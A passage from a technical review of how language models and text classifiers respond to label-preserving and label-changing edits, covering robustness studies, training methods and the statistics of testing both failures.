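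Huang and colleagues then put the original problem and its solution into the prompt as an example. With this example, o1-mini corrected 24 of its errors on the hard versions and made 24 new ones. The researchers attribute the new errors to the misleading example, though some answers would probably have changed in a second run anyway. They also tested 15 models with a randomly chosen example instead, and 14 of them did better on the hard versions with the original problem.

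### Numerical claims edited both ways

Accuracy may fall after label-changing edits simply because the model handles edited text poorly, so label-preserving edits of the same kind serve as a control. Aarnes and Setty used three edits in both forms: writing a number in words, rounding it, and replacing it with a range. For example, if the evidence gives a figure of 25%, "between 20 and 30 percent" keeps a true claim true, while "between 30 and 40 percent" makes it false. The table shows how often models answered correctly without any examples in the prompt.

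| Model | Rounded, still true | Rounded, now false | Range, still true | Range, now false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 93.5% | 73.4% | 92.0% |
| o3 | 74.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 88.8% | 55.3% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.2% | 68.2% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 60.7% | 95.3% | 43.9% | 93.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of these models at rejecting false claims and the worst at accepting true ones. GPT-4o mini was the reverse. A test with only one kind of edit would have ranked one of them first and the other last, even though much of the difference between them is in how readily each answers "false".

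If both versions come from the same claims, as their equal numbers suggest, the two columns for an edit also set bounds on joint accuracy. For claims with a range, GPT-5's joint accuracy must lie between 65% and 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's between 37% and 44%.

GPT-5 accepted only 76% of the true claims before any edit and 73% to 75% of the label-preserving versions, so the drop was small. It also rejected 86% of the claims in which a wrong number appeared in words. It therefore showed little of either failure on these ordinary changes to numbers, and its low scores came from the minus signs and hidden digits.

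The prompt with examples of false claims raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B without reasoning from 80% to 89% on false ranges, but lowered it from 62% to 44% on true ranges. The examples were all labelled "false", and the model seems to have partly learned to reject unusual numbers whether or not they matched the evidence.

### Logic problems edited both ways

Suppose three books stand on a shelf. The red book is leftmost, and the blue book is to the right of the yellow book. Changing "right" to "left" swaps the blue and yellow books. The answer to "Which book is leftmost?" is still red, but the answer to "Which book is rightmost?" changes from blue to yellow.

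Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, made edits like this automatically. They translated each problem into logical symbols and replaced one operator with another, such as "greater than" with "less than" or "or" with "and". A solver worked out whether the answer had changed, and a language model rewrote the affected sentence to match the new symbols. Three people checked a sample of 90 rewritten sentences, and a majority accepted 89. This largely removes the problem of ambiguous wording.

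Unlike paraphrases, the label-preserving edits change the meaning of the sentence but not the answer to the question. A model can give the right answer by reasoning correctly about the new sentence or by overlooking the change.

The team tested seven small models from 2024 and 2025 on two collections of problems. In FOLIO, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, and in Logical Deduction, it must answer questions about the order of objects. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unedited versions of the same problems.

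| Model | FOLIO, answer preserved | FOLIO, answer changed | Deduction, answer preserved | Deduction, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | −5.6 | −27.3 | −4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.4 | −29.3 | −2.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.9 | −16.0 | +3.4 | −7.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | +2.8 | −13.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | −4.1 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
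| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | +3.1 | −8.2 |

On FOLIO, every model lost more accuracy when the answer changed than when it stayed the same, and most of the differences were large. On Logical Deduction, the results varied. Qwen3 4B solved over 95% of the problems whether or not the answer changed, so even a small model from 2025 could follow these edits.

The researchers also recorded how often a model gave the original answer when it was no longer correct. This happened on 16% to 42% of the altered FOLIO problems and 3% to 24% of the altered Logical Deduction problems. Qwen3 4B had the lowest rate on both.

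Some of the matches counted in these rates are coincidental, so the rates are not direct evidence of recall. FOLIO has three possible answers: true, false and uncertain. A model that picks one of the two wrong answers at random will repeat the original half the time. Gemma 3 27B got about 43% of the altered FOLIO problems wrong and repeated the original answer on 28%, which is about 64% of its errors. Across the seven models, this share ranges from 49% to 69%, so for some of them the retention rate is no higher than random errors would produce.

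Greater difficulty is still a plausible explanation. Thatikonda and colleagues note that a new answer often requires substantially different reasoning, and they suggest that Qwen3 4B's drop on FOLIO reflects this difficulty more than recall. The control is also imperfect, because the label-preserving edits came from 68 FOLIO problems and the label-changing edits from a different set of 50. Testing a model on newly written problems with the same structure as the altered ones would show how hard the new reasoning is when there is no old answer to recall.

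The study also made several label-preserving edits to the same problem, one after another. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but individual answers did. For Gemma 3 27B, a single edit to a FOLIO problem turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 16% of cases. On Logical Deduction, fewer than 1% of answers from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash changed in this way. On problems from the American law-school admission test, the figure rose from 11% after one edit to 23% after three. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

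### Accuracy that rises while a model stops responding

The closest match between the two kinds of edit comes from *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026), which followed a small model through training. Its problems are made of sentences such as "Every dax is a wug" and "Every wug is a fep", and the question might be whether a dax is a fep or a zup. Changing the second sentence to "Every wug is a zup" changes the answer from fep to zup and keeps the same two options. A program confirms the correct answer by following the chains of sentences, so nobody has to judge it.

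The model was GPT-2, from 2019, with 124 million parameters. The researchers trained it with COCONUT, a method that first teaches a model to write out its reasoning and then replaces the written steps with internal vectors that nobody can read, one step at each new stage of training. They gave the model the same 345 problems with both kinds of edit.

| Pass through the training data | Correct when the edit preserved the answer | Correct when the edit changed the answer |
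|---|---|---|
| 15th | 79.4% | 62.6% |
| 16th | 86.7% | 43.2% |
| 48th | 96.8% | 20.9% |

Jin and colleagues point out that the model may have passed the label-preserving edits by ignoring them, so the first column doesn't prove that it could handle edited text. Difficulty could still have contributed to the fall in the second column, but it can't fully explain it, because guessing between the two options would have given about half right answers, and the model got only a fifth right.

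Individual answers on a larger set of 405 problems with label-changing edits show the same pattern. The fully trained model solved 391 of the problems in their original form. After the edit, it gave the new correct answer to 65 of those and the old answer to the other 326. Earlier in training, some of its wrong answers to the edited versions had differed from the original answer, but by the end every error on these 391 problems repeated it.

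The model had not seen these test problems in training, so it had no stored answers to recall. It must have relied instead on a clue in the sentences that usually goes with the correct answer and that the edit left in place. Repeating the original answer is therefore evidence of undersensitivity, but does not by itself show that a model has memorised the problem.

Between the 15th and 48th passes, the COCONUT model's accuracy on the unedited problems rose from 80% to 97%, while the share of those correct answers that also changed correctly after the edit fell from 68% to 17%. Ordinary accuracy therefore did not reveal the decline. A GPT-2 that kept writing out its reasoning had a lower ordinary accuracy, about 76%, but 73% of its correct answers also changed correctly after the edit. Its joint accuracy was about 55%, compared with 16% for the COCONUT model.

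The researchers traced the loss to the removal of written steps. The largest fall came between the 15th and 16th passes, when they removed the third step, and it affected problems with exactly three steps most. Two more training runs with different random starting points showed a similar fall at the same point. Delaying the removal by six passes delayed the fall by six passes. The responsiveness of Llama 3.2 1B, a newer and larger model, also fell as its accuracy rose, by 42 points over two stages.

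Knowing when the loss occurred led the researchers to a partial remedy. They trained each internal vector to predict the first token of the concept that the replaced step had reached, such as "wug" in "Every dax is a wug". With a shortened version of this training, the share of correct answers that changed correctly after an edit rose from 10% to 30%, and ordinary accuracy did not fall.

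## Training experiments on text models

Researchers can test a finished model for either failure, but to learn whether reducing one increases the other, they have to change how they train the model and measure both failures before and after. On MNIST digits, training for robustness within a large radius made networks undersensitive. Text has no pixels in which to measure a radius, so the equivalent experiment needs lists of which words a model should treat alike and which it should distinguish.

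### Training on synonyms alone

Chen and colleagues ran this experiment with BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks. MNLI asks whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it undecided. The other task was to recognise duplicate Quora questions. The team measured each failure with an automatic attack:

- The synonym attack, modelled on TextFooler, can replace any number of words with synonyms. It succeeds if the output changes.
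- The antonym attack swaps a single word for an antonym from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It succeeds if the output stays the same.

The team ran the antonym attack only on pairs where substituting an antonym was likely to change the label. This excluded neutral MNLI pairs and question pairs that were not duplicates.

The main training method, SAFER, randomly replaces words in the training sentences with synonyms and keeps the original labels. It used the same synonym lists as the attack. The team also tried A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training. The table gives the results on MNLI, in per cent.

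| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| RoBERTa, normal | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0 | 19.8 | 56.8 |

SAFER cut the synonym attack's successes by about two thirds but raised undersensitivity to antonyms by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. (The paper's text gives BERT's starting rate as 56%.) These figures are averages of three runs that differed by only about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. On the Quora task, the antonym attack's success rate rose by 5 or 6 points. On MNLI, smaller training batches further lowered the synonym attack's success rate and further raised the antonym attack's.

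A2T made only RoBERTa more vulnerable to antonyms, and only by one or two points, although Chen and colleagues describe both methods as having this effect. BERT became less vulnerable to both attacks on both tasks. On Quora questions, its synonym rate fell from 21% to 15% and its antonym rate from 45% to 36%. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between the two failures, though A2T protects less well against synonyms than the other method and its figures seem to come from single runs.

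SAFER's effect also depends on the type of label-changing edit. When the team added or removed "not" instead of swapping in an antonym, SAFER made models more undersensitive on Quora questions but had no significant effect on MNLI.

### Adding antonyms to the training

Chen and colleagues then designed a training objective that covers both kinds of change, which they call balanced adversarial training. For each training sentence x with label y, a program makes a synonym version x_s and an antonym version x_a. The objective compares their representations, the lists of numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a label. The pairwise version minimises

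−log p(y | x) + α d(x, x_s) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_a))

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and d is the distance between two representations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

- The first term is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident in the correct label.
- The second term grows as the synonym version moves away from the original, so training pulls the two together.
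- The third term penalises an antonym version that lies closer to the original than the margin m. With m = 1, which worked best, training keeps pushing the two apart as far as the scale allows.

The weights α and β set the balance between the two kinds of change. A second version, the triplet loss, replaces the last two terms with λ max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)). This compares the two distances directly and asks only that the antonym version be farther away than the synonym version by at least m. It gave slightly better results overall:

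| Model and task | Antonym success, normal → balanced | Synonym success, normal → balanced | Synonym success, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 57.5 → 34.3 | 36.6 → 25.7 | 10.6 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 55.9 → 33.0 | 30.9 → 27.5 | 10.0 |
| BERT, Quora | 44.9 → 16.2 | 21.2 → 15.7 | 4.8 |
| RoBERTa, Quora | 40.5 → 13.0 | 18.9 → 16.9 | 4.9 |

Both failures were rarer with balanced training than with normal training, and accuracy barely changed. But balanced training provided less than half of SAFER's protection against synonyms, and almost none of it for RoBERTa.

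The fall in the antonym attack's success rate probably overstates the improvement, because replacing a word with its antonym does not always change the true label. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", and the hypothesis is that we should have some outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" makes the premise odd, but the hypothesis still follows. A model that keeps its answer is right, but it is scored as wrong. Balanced training pushes every antonym version away from its original without checking its label, so it may partly teach the model to change its answer whenever a word is replaced with its antonym. This oversensitivity would also lower the attack's success rate.

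### When every edit in training changes the label

*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in image-caption models. It studied CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. CLIP often fails to detect small changes to a caption, so several groups had trained it further on captions edited to be wrong. Kamath and colleagues added the missing control, captions edited so that they still fit. For example, a picture of brown grass came with the original caption "brown grass", the wrong caption "blue grass" and the still-fitting caption "chestnut grass".

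A model passes the usual test if it scores the original caption above the wrong one. The stricter test requires both correct captions to score above the wrong one. Brittleness is the share of pictures for which only one of the two correct captions scores above the wrong one. The table gives percentages for edits that replace a word or phrase.

| Further training of CLIP | Usual test | Stricter test | Brittleness |
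|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| DAC-LLM, an earlier method using wrong captions | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Wrong captions only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Correct rewordings only | 58.5 | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| Both | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |

DAC-LLM gained 26 points on the usual test and 2 on the stricter one. On average, it scored the correct rewordings lower than the wrong captions. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data. If every edited caption in training is wrong, a model can do well by detecting the edit without checking whether it makes the caption wrong. A model trained only on correct rewordings can instead learn that edits never make a caption wrong.

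Brittleness rose in ten of 14 comparisons with CLIP, which covered seven earlier models and two kinds of edit. When the researchers trained on wrong captions themselves, brittleness fell slightly for replaced words and rose from 21.7% to 25.1% for swapped phrases. Training on both kinds improved every measure for replaced words. For swapped phrases, it raised scores on both tests by more than 11 points but left brittleness a point above CLIP's, so learning to tolerate one kind of edit did not carry over to the other.

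### Minimal edits as training data

Other researchers trained models on label-changing edits for a different reason, to stop the models from relying on misleading clues. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Workers spent about five minutes on each review.

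In the original reviews, "horror" was associated with negative labels and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers had no reason to change such words, so once the edited reviews were added, each word appeared with both labels and no longer predicted either. The table compares models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited versions. The last three columns show accuracy on other kinds of text.

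| Model and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, originals | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| BiLSTM, half edited | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |
| BERT, originals | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, half edited | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The edited data helped both models with edited reviews and with unfamiliar text. BERT gained less, having started from a much better position.

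*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports a less encouraging result for the other half of the same collection, for which Kaushik and colleagues had asked workers to edit sentence pairs from SNLI so that the relation between the sentences changed. RoBERTa trained on these 8,300 original and edited pairs did no better on MNLI, whose sentences come from a wider range of sources, than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Both models did better than one trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone.

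In one test, Huang and colleagues added the phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which leaves the label unchanged. The model trained on edited pairs did worse than both of the others, so training on label-changing edits had made it more oversensitive. The researchers speculate that the edited pairs strengthened a link between negation words and the label "contradiction" that the original pairs already contained. They also point to a lack of variety in the edited collection, which contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one.

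### What narrow edits leave out

Joshi and He (2021) explain why such edits can backfire in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a premise describes a woman with two children who are eating a pizza. A worker makes the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have made it false, but because the worker left "two" in place, the word appears in both a true hypothesis and a false one. A simple model therefore learns to give the number no weight, as it does with "horror" in a film review.

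They made this precise with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1. The input contains two groups of features that really bear on the label, r₁ and r₂, and a third group that only happens to go with it. On average, r₁ equals yμ₁ and r₂ equals yμ₂. An editor reverses the label by moving r₁ to −yμ₁ and leaves r₂ alone. The edited example has the label −y, but its r₂ still averages yμ₂. Over the originals and their edited versions together, the average of the label times r₂ is

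½μ₂ + ½(−μ₂) = 0

The best linear model on this data therefore gives r₂ a weight of zero. It also gives the misleading features a weight of zero, which is the benefit Kaushik and colleagues wanted.

Whether the benefit outweighs the loss depends on a, the share of the real signal that lies in r₁. Joshi and He assume that the misleading features are as strong in training as all the real ones together. They measure error as the expected squared difference from the output of an ideal model. On those assumptions the error is (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with edited data and 1/6 without it, so the edits help only if a is above one half. (The paper states a threshold of about 0.77, but its assumptions lead to one half.)

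RoBERTa behaved similarly. Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained on 1,400 examples at a time. The columns show accuracy on each type of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number or quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

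Each model improved on the edits it had seen and did worse than the ordinary model on the other types, except that training on inserted words also raised accuracy on deleted words from 65.8% to 69.8%. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, carried over better to other types of edit. On BoolQ, however, training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. With the number of examples held at 1,400, mixing more types of edit steadily raised accuracy on MNLI.

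These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. The clearest gains outside the original collection are for sentiment. A few evaluative words determine the sentiment of most reviews, so workers' edits probably cover much of what matters, whereas the relation between two sentences can depend on almost any word. The studies also tested different things. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on the edited SNLI pairs rose from 55% to 67% when edited pairs replaced most of the ordinary ones in training. Huang and colleagues did not dispute this, but tested whether the improvement extends to new material.

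The effect also depends on the model and the number of examples. Joshi and He found that edited pairs barely changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI, from 59.7% to 60.2%, and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. The edits helped with fewer than about 2,000 examples, but ordinary data was better beyond that. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied changes to reviews, which in some settings worked better than minimal edits made by hand.

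All of these classifiers date from 2019 or earlier. The experiments show how narrow training data can mislead a model, but the size of the effects is weak evidence about current systems.

### Reinforcement learning on altered problems

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and receives a reward if its answer is good. In the closest recent counterpart to the earlier experiments, researchers alter mathematics problems so that they have no solution. In one example, they remove the starting point from a puzzle about consecutive numbers on a blackboard. The right response changes from a number to "I don't know", so a model that still gives a number has failed to respond to the change.

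Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that reinforcement learning on solvable problems alone makes this failure more common. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of unsolvable problems before training and 8% afterwards. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions and rewarded the model for declining those. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary training, then mixed training, in per cent.

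| Model | Unsolvable problems declined | GSM8K solved | MATH-500 solved | AMC 2023 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 | 70 → 70 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 | 72 → 72 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 | 43 → 40 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 | 70 → 70 | 57 → 47 |

A trade-off remains, but it is favourable, with gains of more than 70 points and losses mostly below 5. The larger losses on AMC are weak evidence, because that test has only 40 problems. The smallest model also lost 10 points on AMC, but it declined to answer almost none of the problems, so excessive caution cannot explain its loss. The losses were clearer when half of the training problems were unsolvable, with average accuracy falling from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

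Some of that harm may come from faulty data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that about 13% did not meet the standard. If a problem labelled "unsolvable" still has a solution, training rewards the model for declining when it should answer.

The form of the reward can matter more than the mix of problems. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. After supervised training on counterexamples alone, it no longer recognised any true theorems, although its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55%. Reinforcement learning with a different reward for abstaining, still with no true theorems in the training data, raised recognition of true theorems to 66%, compared with 27% at the start. Two forms of reward gave results 33 points apart with the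 same data and starting point.

Mixed edits have also helped reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained them on two kinds of pair. In one, a language model had made an answer better or worse in a particular respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model had to prefer the better version. In the other, the researchers attached two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither was any use, and labelled the pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

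−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) turns the difference into the probability of preferring the first answer. The loss is lowest when Δ = 0.

In one comparison, this training raised accuracy at picking the better answer from 80.6% to 85.2%. When the text was reworded or changed in other ways that preserve meaning, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.9%. Every mixture that included ties led to higher accuracy on both tests than quality-changing pairs alone. Since accuracy rose on both tests, there was no sign in these models of a trade-off between responding to quality and ignoring style.

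### Rewarding agreement

Some recent methods train only on rewordings. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for giving similar answers to several paraphrases of a question, without checking whether those answers are correct. Compared with training on reference answers, this raised content consistency from 47.5% to 59.3% and accuracy, as judged by a language model, from 52% to 59%, but word overlap with the reference answers fell from 37.4% to 23.5%. A model that gave the same answer to every question would earn the full reward for agreement.

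Agreement on the paraphrases themselves can also rise for bad reasons. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that it includes cases in which a model gets both wordings wrong. They trained models on puzzles about the order of people in a line. Reinforcement learning improved performance on puzzles outside the training set, while a supervised method had little effect. Neither removed all the failures.

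GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that GRPO therefore never compares answers to two versions of a prompt. If the reward model favours different things in answers to the two versions, training can make the answers differ more. The paper reports that one reward model scored the same response more highly when the prompt described the user as white or male.

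This gap matters less when a program can check each answer. A model that solves both the original problem and the altered one earns the full reward on each, so training doesn't require comparing the two. *ReverseMath* (2026) produces altered problems by hiding a number in the original, supplying the original's answer and asking for the hidden number. A second model checks that the new problem has a unique solution, which makes the problem usable for reinforcement learning.

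### Trade-offs that come from the method

A refund classifier can be thought of as having a threshold for how much evidence it needs before an edit changes its answer. Raising the threshold makes it ignore more misspellings but also miss more real refusals. This trade-off is unavoidable while the evidence stays the same. Training that improves the evidence can reduce both errors, for example by teaching the classifier that changing "approved" to "denied" matters and misspelling it as "aproved" does not.

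SAFER's results seem to come largely from a higher threshold, since its training sentences never include an edit that changes the label. The caption experiments show both effects. Giving more weight to wrong captions raised accuracy on the usual test, and dropping the correct rewordings raised it further but made the model more brittle. Yet on captions with replaced words, every mixture of wrong captions and correct rewordings beat the original CLIP on both measures. A trade-off between two trained models is therefore weak evidence of a limit that applies to all models.

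The task itself allows a classifier to avoid both failures, since the oracle has neither. But no classifier can always be right when the text does not determine the correct answer. Suppose an employee means to write "We have now approved your refund" but types "not" instead of "now". The classifier receives the same words as in a genuine refusal, so it must give both messages the same output. If the correct answer is what the employee meant, one of those outputs is wrong, whatever the training data.

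## Measuring both failures in a language model

A tester has to measure both failures on the same messages to find out whether new training has improved a refund classifier or only made it change its answers more readily. The simplest design uses groups of three messages: an original, a version with the same true label, and a version with a different one.

### Building the groups

The test has seven steps:

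1. Choose base items from the task without looking at the model's answers to them.
2. Edit each item in one way that should preserve its true label and in another that should change it.
3. Have people label every version without telling them what the editor intended.
4. Remove versions with no clear label and, if the test concerns ordinary use, versions that nobody would plausibly write.
5. Check that the two edits to each item are about the same size.
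6. Run the model several times on every version and score each group as a whole.
7. Report the uncertainty, treating related items as one observation.

In "We have approved your refund", one edit could replace "approved" with "granted", which preserves the label, and another could replace it with "denied", which changes it. One measure of an edit's size is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Both edits have a distance of six, so they are the same size by this measure. A label-preserving edit that only added a space would be too small to serve as a control. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which studies how irrelevant edits affect attempts to read concepts from a model's internal state, acknowledges this weakness in one of its comparisons, where the control edits are smaller than the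 human rewrites.

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) carried out several of these steps at moderate cost. They had GPT-4o make 17 kinds of edit to existing test items, such as misspelling a word or adding a negation, and discarded edits with a larger Levenshtein distance than expected. For four classification tasks, annotators then rejected texts that were not fluent or lacked the intended change. For most kinds of edit, 70% to 90% of the texts passed this check. In a second round, annotators labelled the remaining texts without seeing the original labels, and the researchers dropped any text the annotators were unsure about.

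### Two bad models with the same average

Suppose a classifier has two possible answers and labels 90 of 100 base items correctly. The table shows how it would score if it ignored every edit and if it reversed its answer after every edit.

| Behaviour | Base items | Label-preserving edits | Label-changing edits | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every edit | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
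| Reverses its answer after every edit | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0% |

The model that ignores edits is right about a label-changing version only when it was wrong about the base item, which happens 10 times. It would score highly on a test with only label-preserving edits, while the model that always reverses its answer would do better on a test with only label-changing edits. Both models average 50% across the two edited columns. Neither gets all three versions right in any group, so joint accuracy is zero.

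The tester has to calculate joint accuracy from the individual groups, because the separate scores do not determine it. For example, a model might score 90% on base items, 85% on label-preserving edits and 80% on label-changing edits. If its errors overlap as much as possible, 20% of groups contain an error and joint accuracy is 80%. If no group contains more than one error, 45% of groups contain an error (10% + 15% + 20%) and joint accuracy is 55%. If the errors are independent, joint accuracy is about 61%.

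Joint accuracy doesn't show which failure occurred, so the tester should also report the rates of oversensitivity and undersensitivity among the groups in which the model got the base item right. If there are more than two possible answers, the tester should count separately the label-changing edits after which the model gives a new but wrong answer.

### When the recorded labels are wrong

If 5% of the edits meant to preserve the label change it, and 10% of those meant to change it do not, a perfect model scores 95% on the first kind of edit and 90% on the second. Its joint accuracy is between 85% and 90%, depending on how often both errors occur in the same group.

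Checking a small sample of edits leaves considerable doubt about the rest. For the riskiest edits in Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues had experts label 35 samples of each kind of edit on each benchmark. Even if all 35 were valid, as many as 8% of the other edits of that kind on that benchmark could be invalid, at the 95% confidence level.

Some researchers use a language model to check the labels instead. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the result depends on the judge. They had language models edit texts to change their labels, then compared the labels given by 15 judge models with those given by people. They measured the label flip rate, which is the share of edited texts whose new label differs from the original. The table gives the rates for 45 texts per task that Qwen2.5-14B edited.

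| Judge | News topic | Film-review sentiment | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 58% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 71% | 93% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, which made the edits | 58% | 93% | 84% |
| BERT, trained on the task | 27% | 87% | 73% |

People judged that most of the edits to news articles changed the topic, but BERT classified most of them as keeping it, even though BERT classifies ordinary news articles much better than Phi-4 does. No single correction would fix the judges' rates of label change, because they were too low in two of the tasks and too high for film reviews. Judges from a different model family with no training on the task tended to come closest to people's rates, but even the best judge differed from them by an average of about 23 percentage points.

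A judge can have a similar flip rate to people and still disagree with them about individual texts. A judge that picked one of the four news topics at random would have a flip rate of 75%, which is closer to the human figure than the rate of any model in the table. A tester should therefore compare the judge's labels with the human labels item by item.

The human labels are also uncertain. Some texts had only two annotators, agreement was moderate, and annotators judged that the label had changed in every edited entailment item. Wang and colleagues suspect that conspicuous inserted words swayed the annotators. In one edited news article, the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals" and ended a losing streak in the stock market. A careful tester would remove this article because its topic could be sport or business and it doesn't read like real news.

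Using two judges is stricter than using one, but edits that both accept may still be invalid. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, one judge accepted 88% to 97% of the control edits and the other accepted 44% to 72%. Their agreement ranged from little better than chance to moderate. The paper kept only the edits that both judges accepted, and treats this as a filter rather than proof that the edits are valid.

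### Separating an edit's effect from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model answers "approved" in 80% of runs however the message is worded, one run before an edit and one run after it will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even though the edit has no effect. Two runs of the unedited prompt would disagree just as often.

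In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) therefore collect several answers to each version and compare them with a permutation test. For example, a model might answer "approved" in nine of ten runs before an edit and three of ten after it. The tester repeatedly shuffles the 20 answers into two random sets of ten. Only about 2% of these shuffles divide the "approved" answers at least as unevenly as nine to three, so the edit probably had an effect.

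If the edit preserved the label, a reliable difference is evidence of oversensitivity. If the edit changed the label, the model passes only if there is a difference and the new answer is right. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that the edit had no effect on the model, especially with few runs. A tester who applies a 5% threshold to 1,000 items must correct for the number of tests, since up to about 50 items could show a difference by chance.

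*Compared to What?* (2026), a study of edits to medical cases, adds a stricter control. It compares each targeted edit with a paraphrase as well as with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. Some edits changed the answers more than rerunning the prompt did, but no more than paraphrasing it. Those changes may have come from the new wording rather than the new information, so a label-changing edit needs to be compared with a label-preserving one.

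Random variation also lowers joint accuracy. If a model answers each of three versions correctly in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. With repeated runs, the tester can estimate the joint accuracy of single answers as

joint accuracy = average over groups of ( p₀ × p₁ × p₂ )

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a correct answer to the base item, the label-preserving version and the label-changing version. Taking the majority answer to each version would give a higher score in this example, but it would describe a system that asks the model several times before responding.

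Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, can make the answers repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model being measured. On a true-or-false question, a model that was right in 51% of runs would become right every time, and one right in 49% would become wrong every time.

### Counting related items once

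Three versions of one message provide less information than three unrelated messages, because a model that misunderstands one version is more likely to misunderstand the others. The usual standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, assumes that all observations are independent. Miller recommends a clustered standard error instead:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

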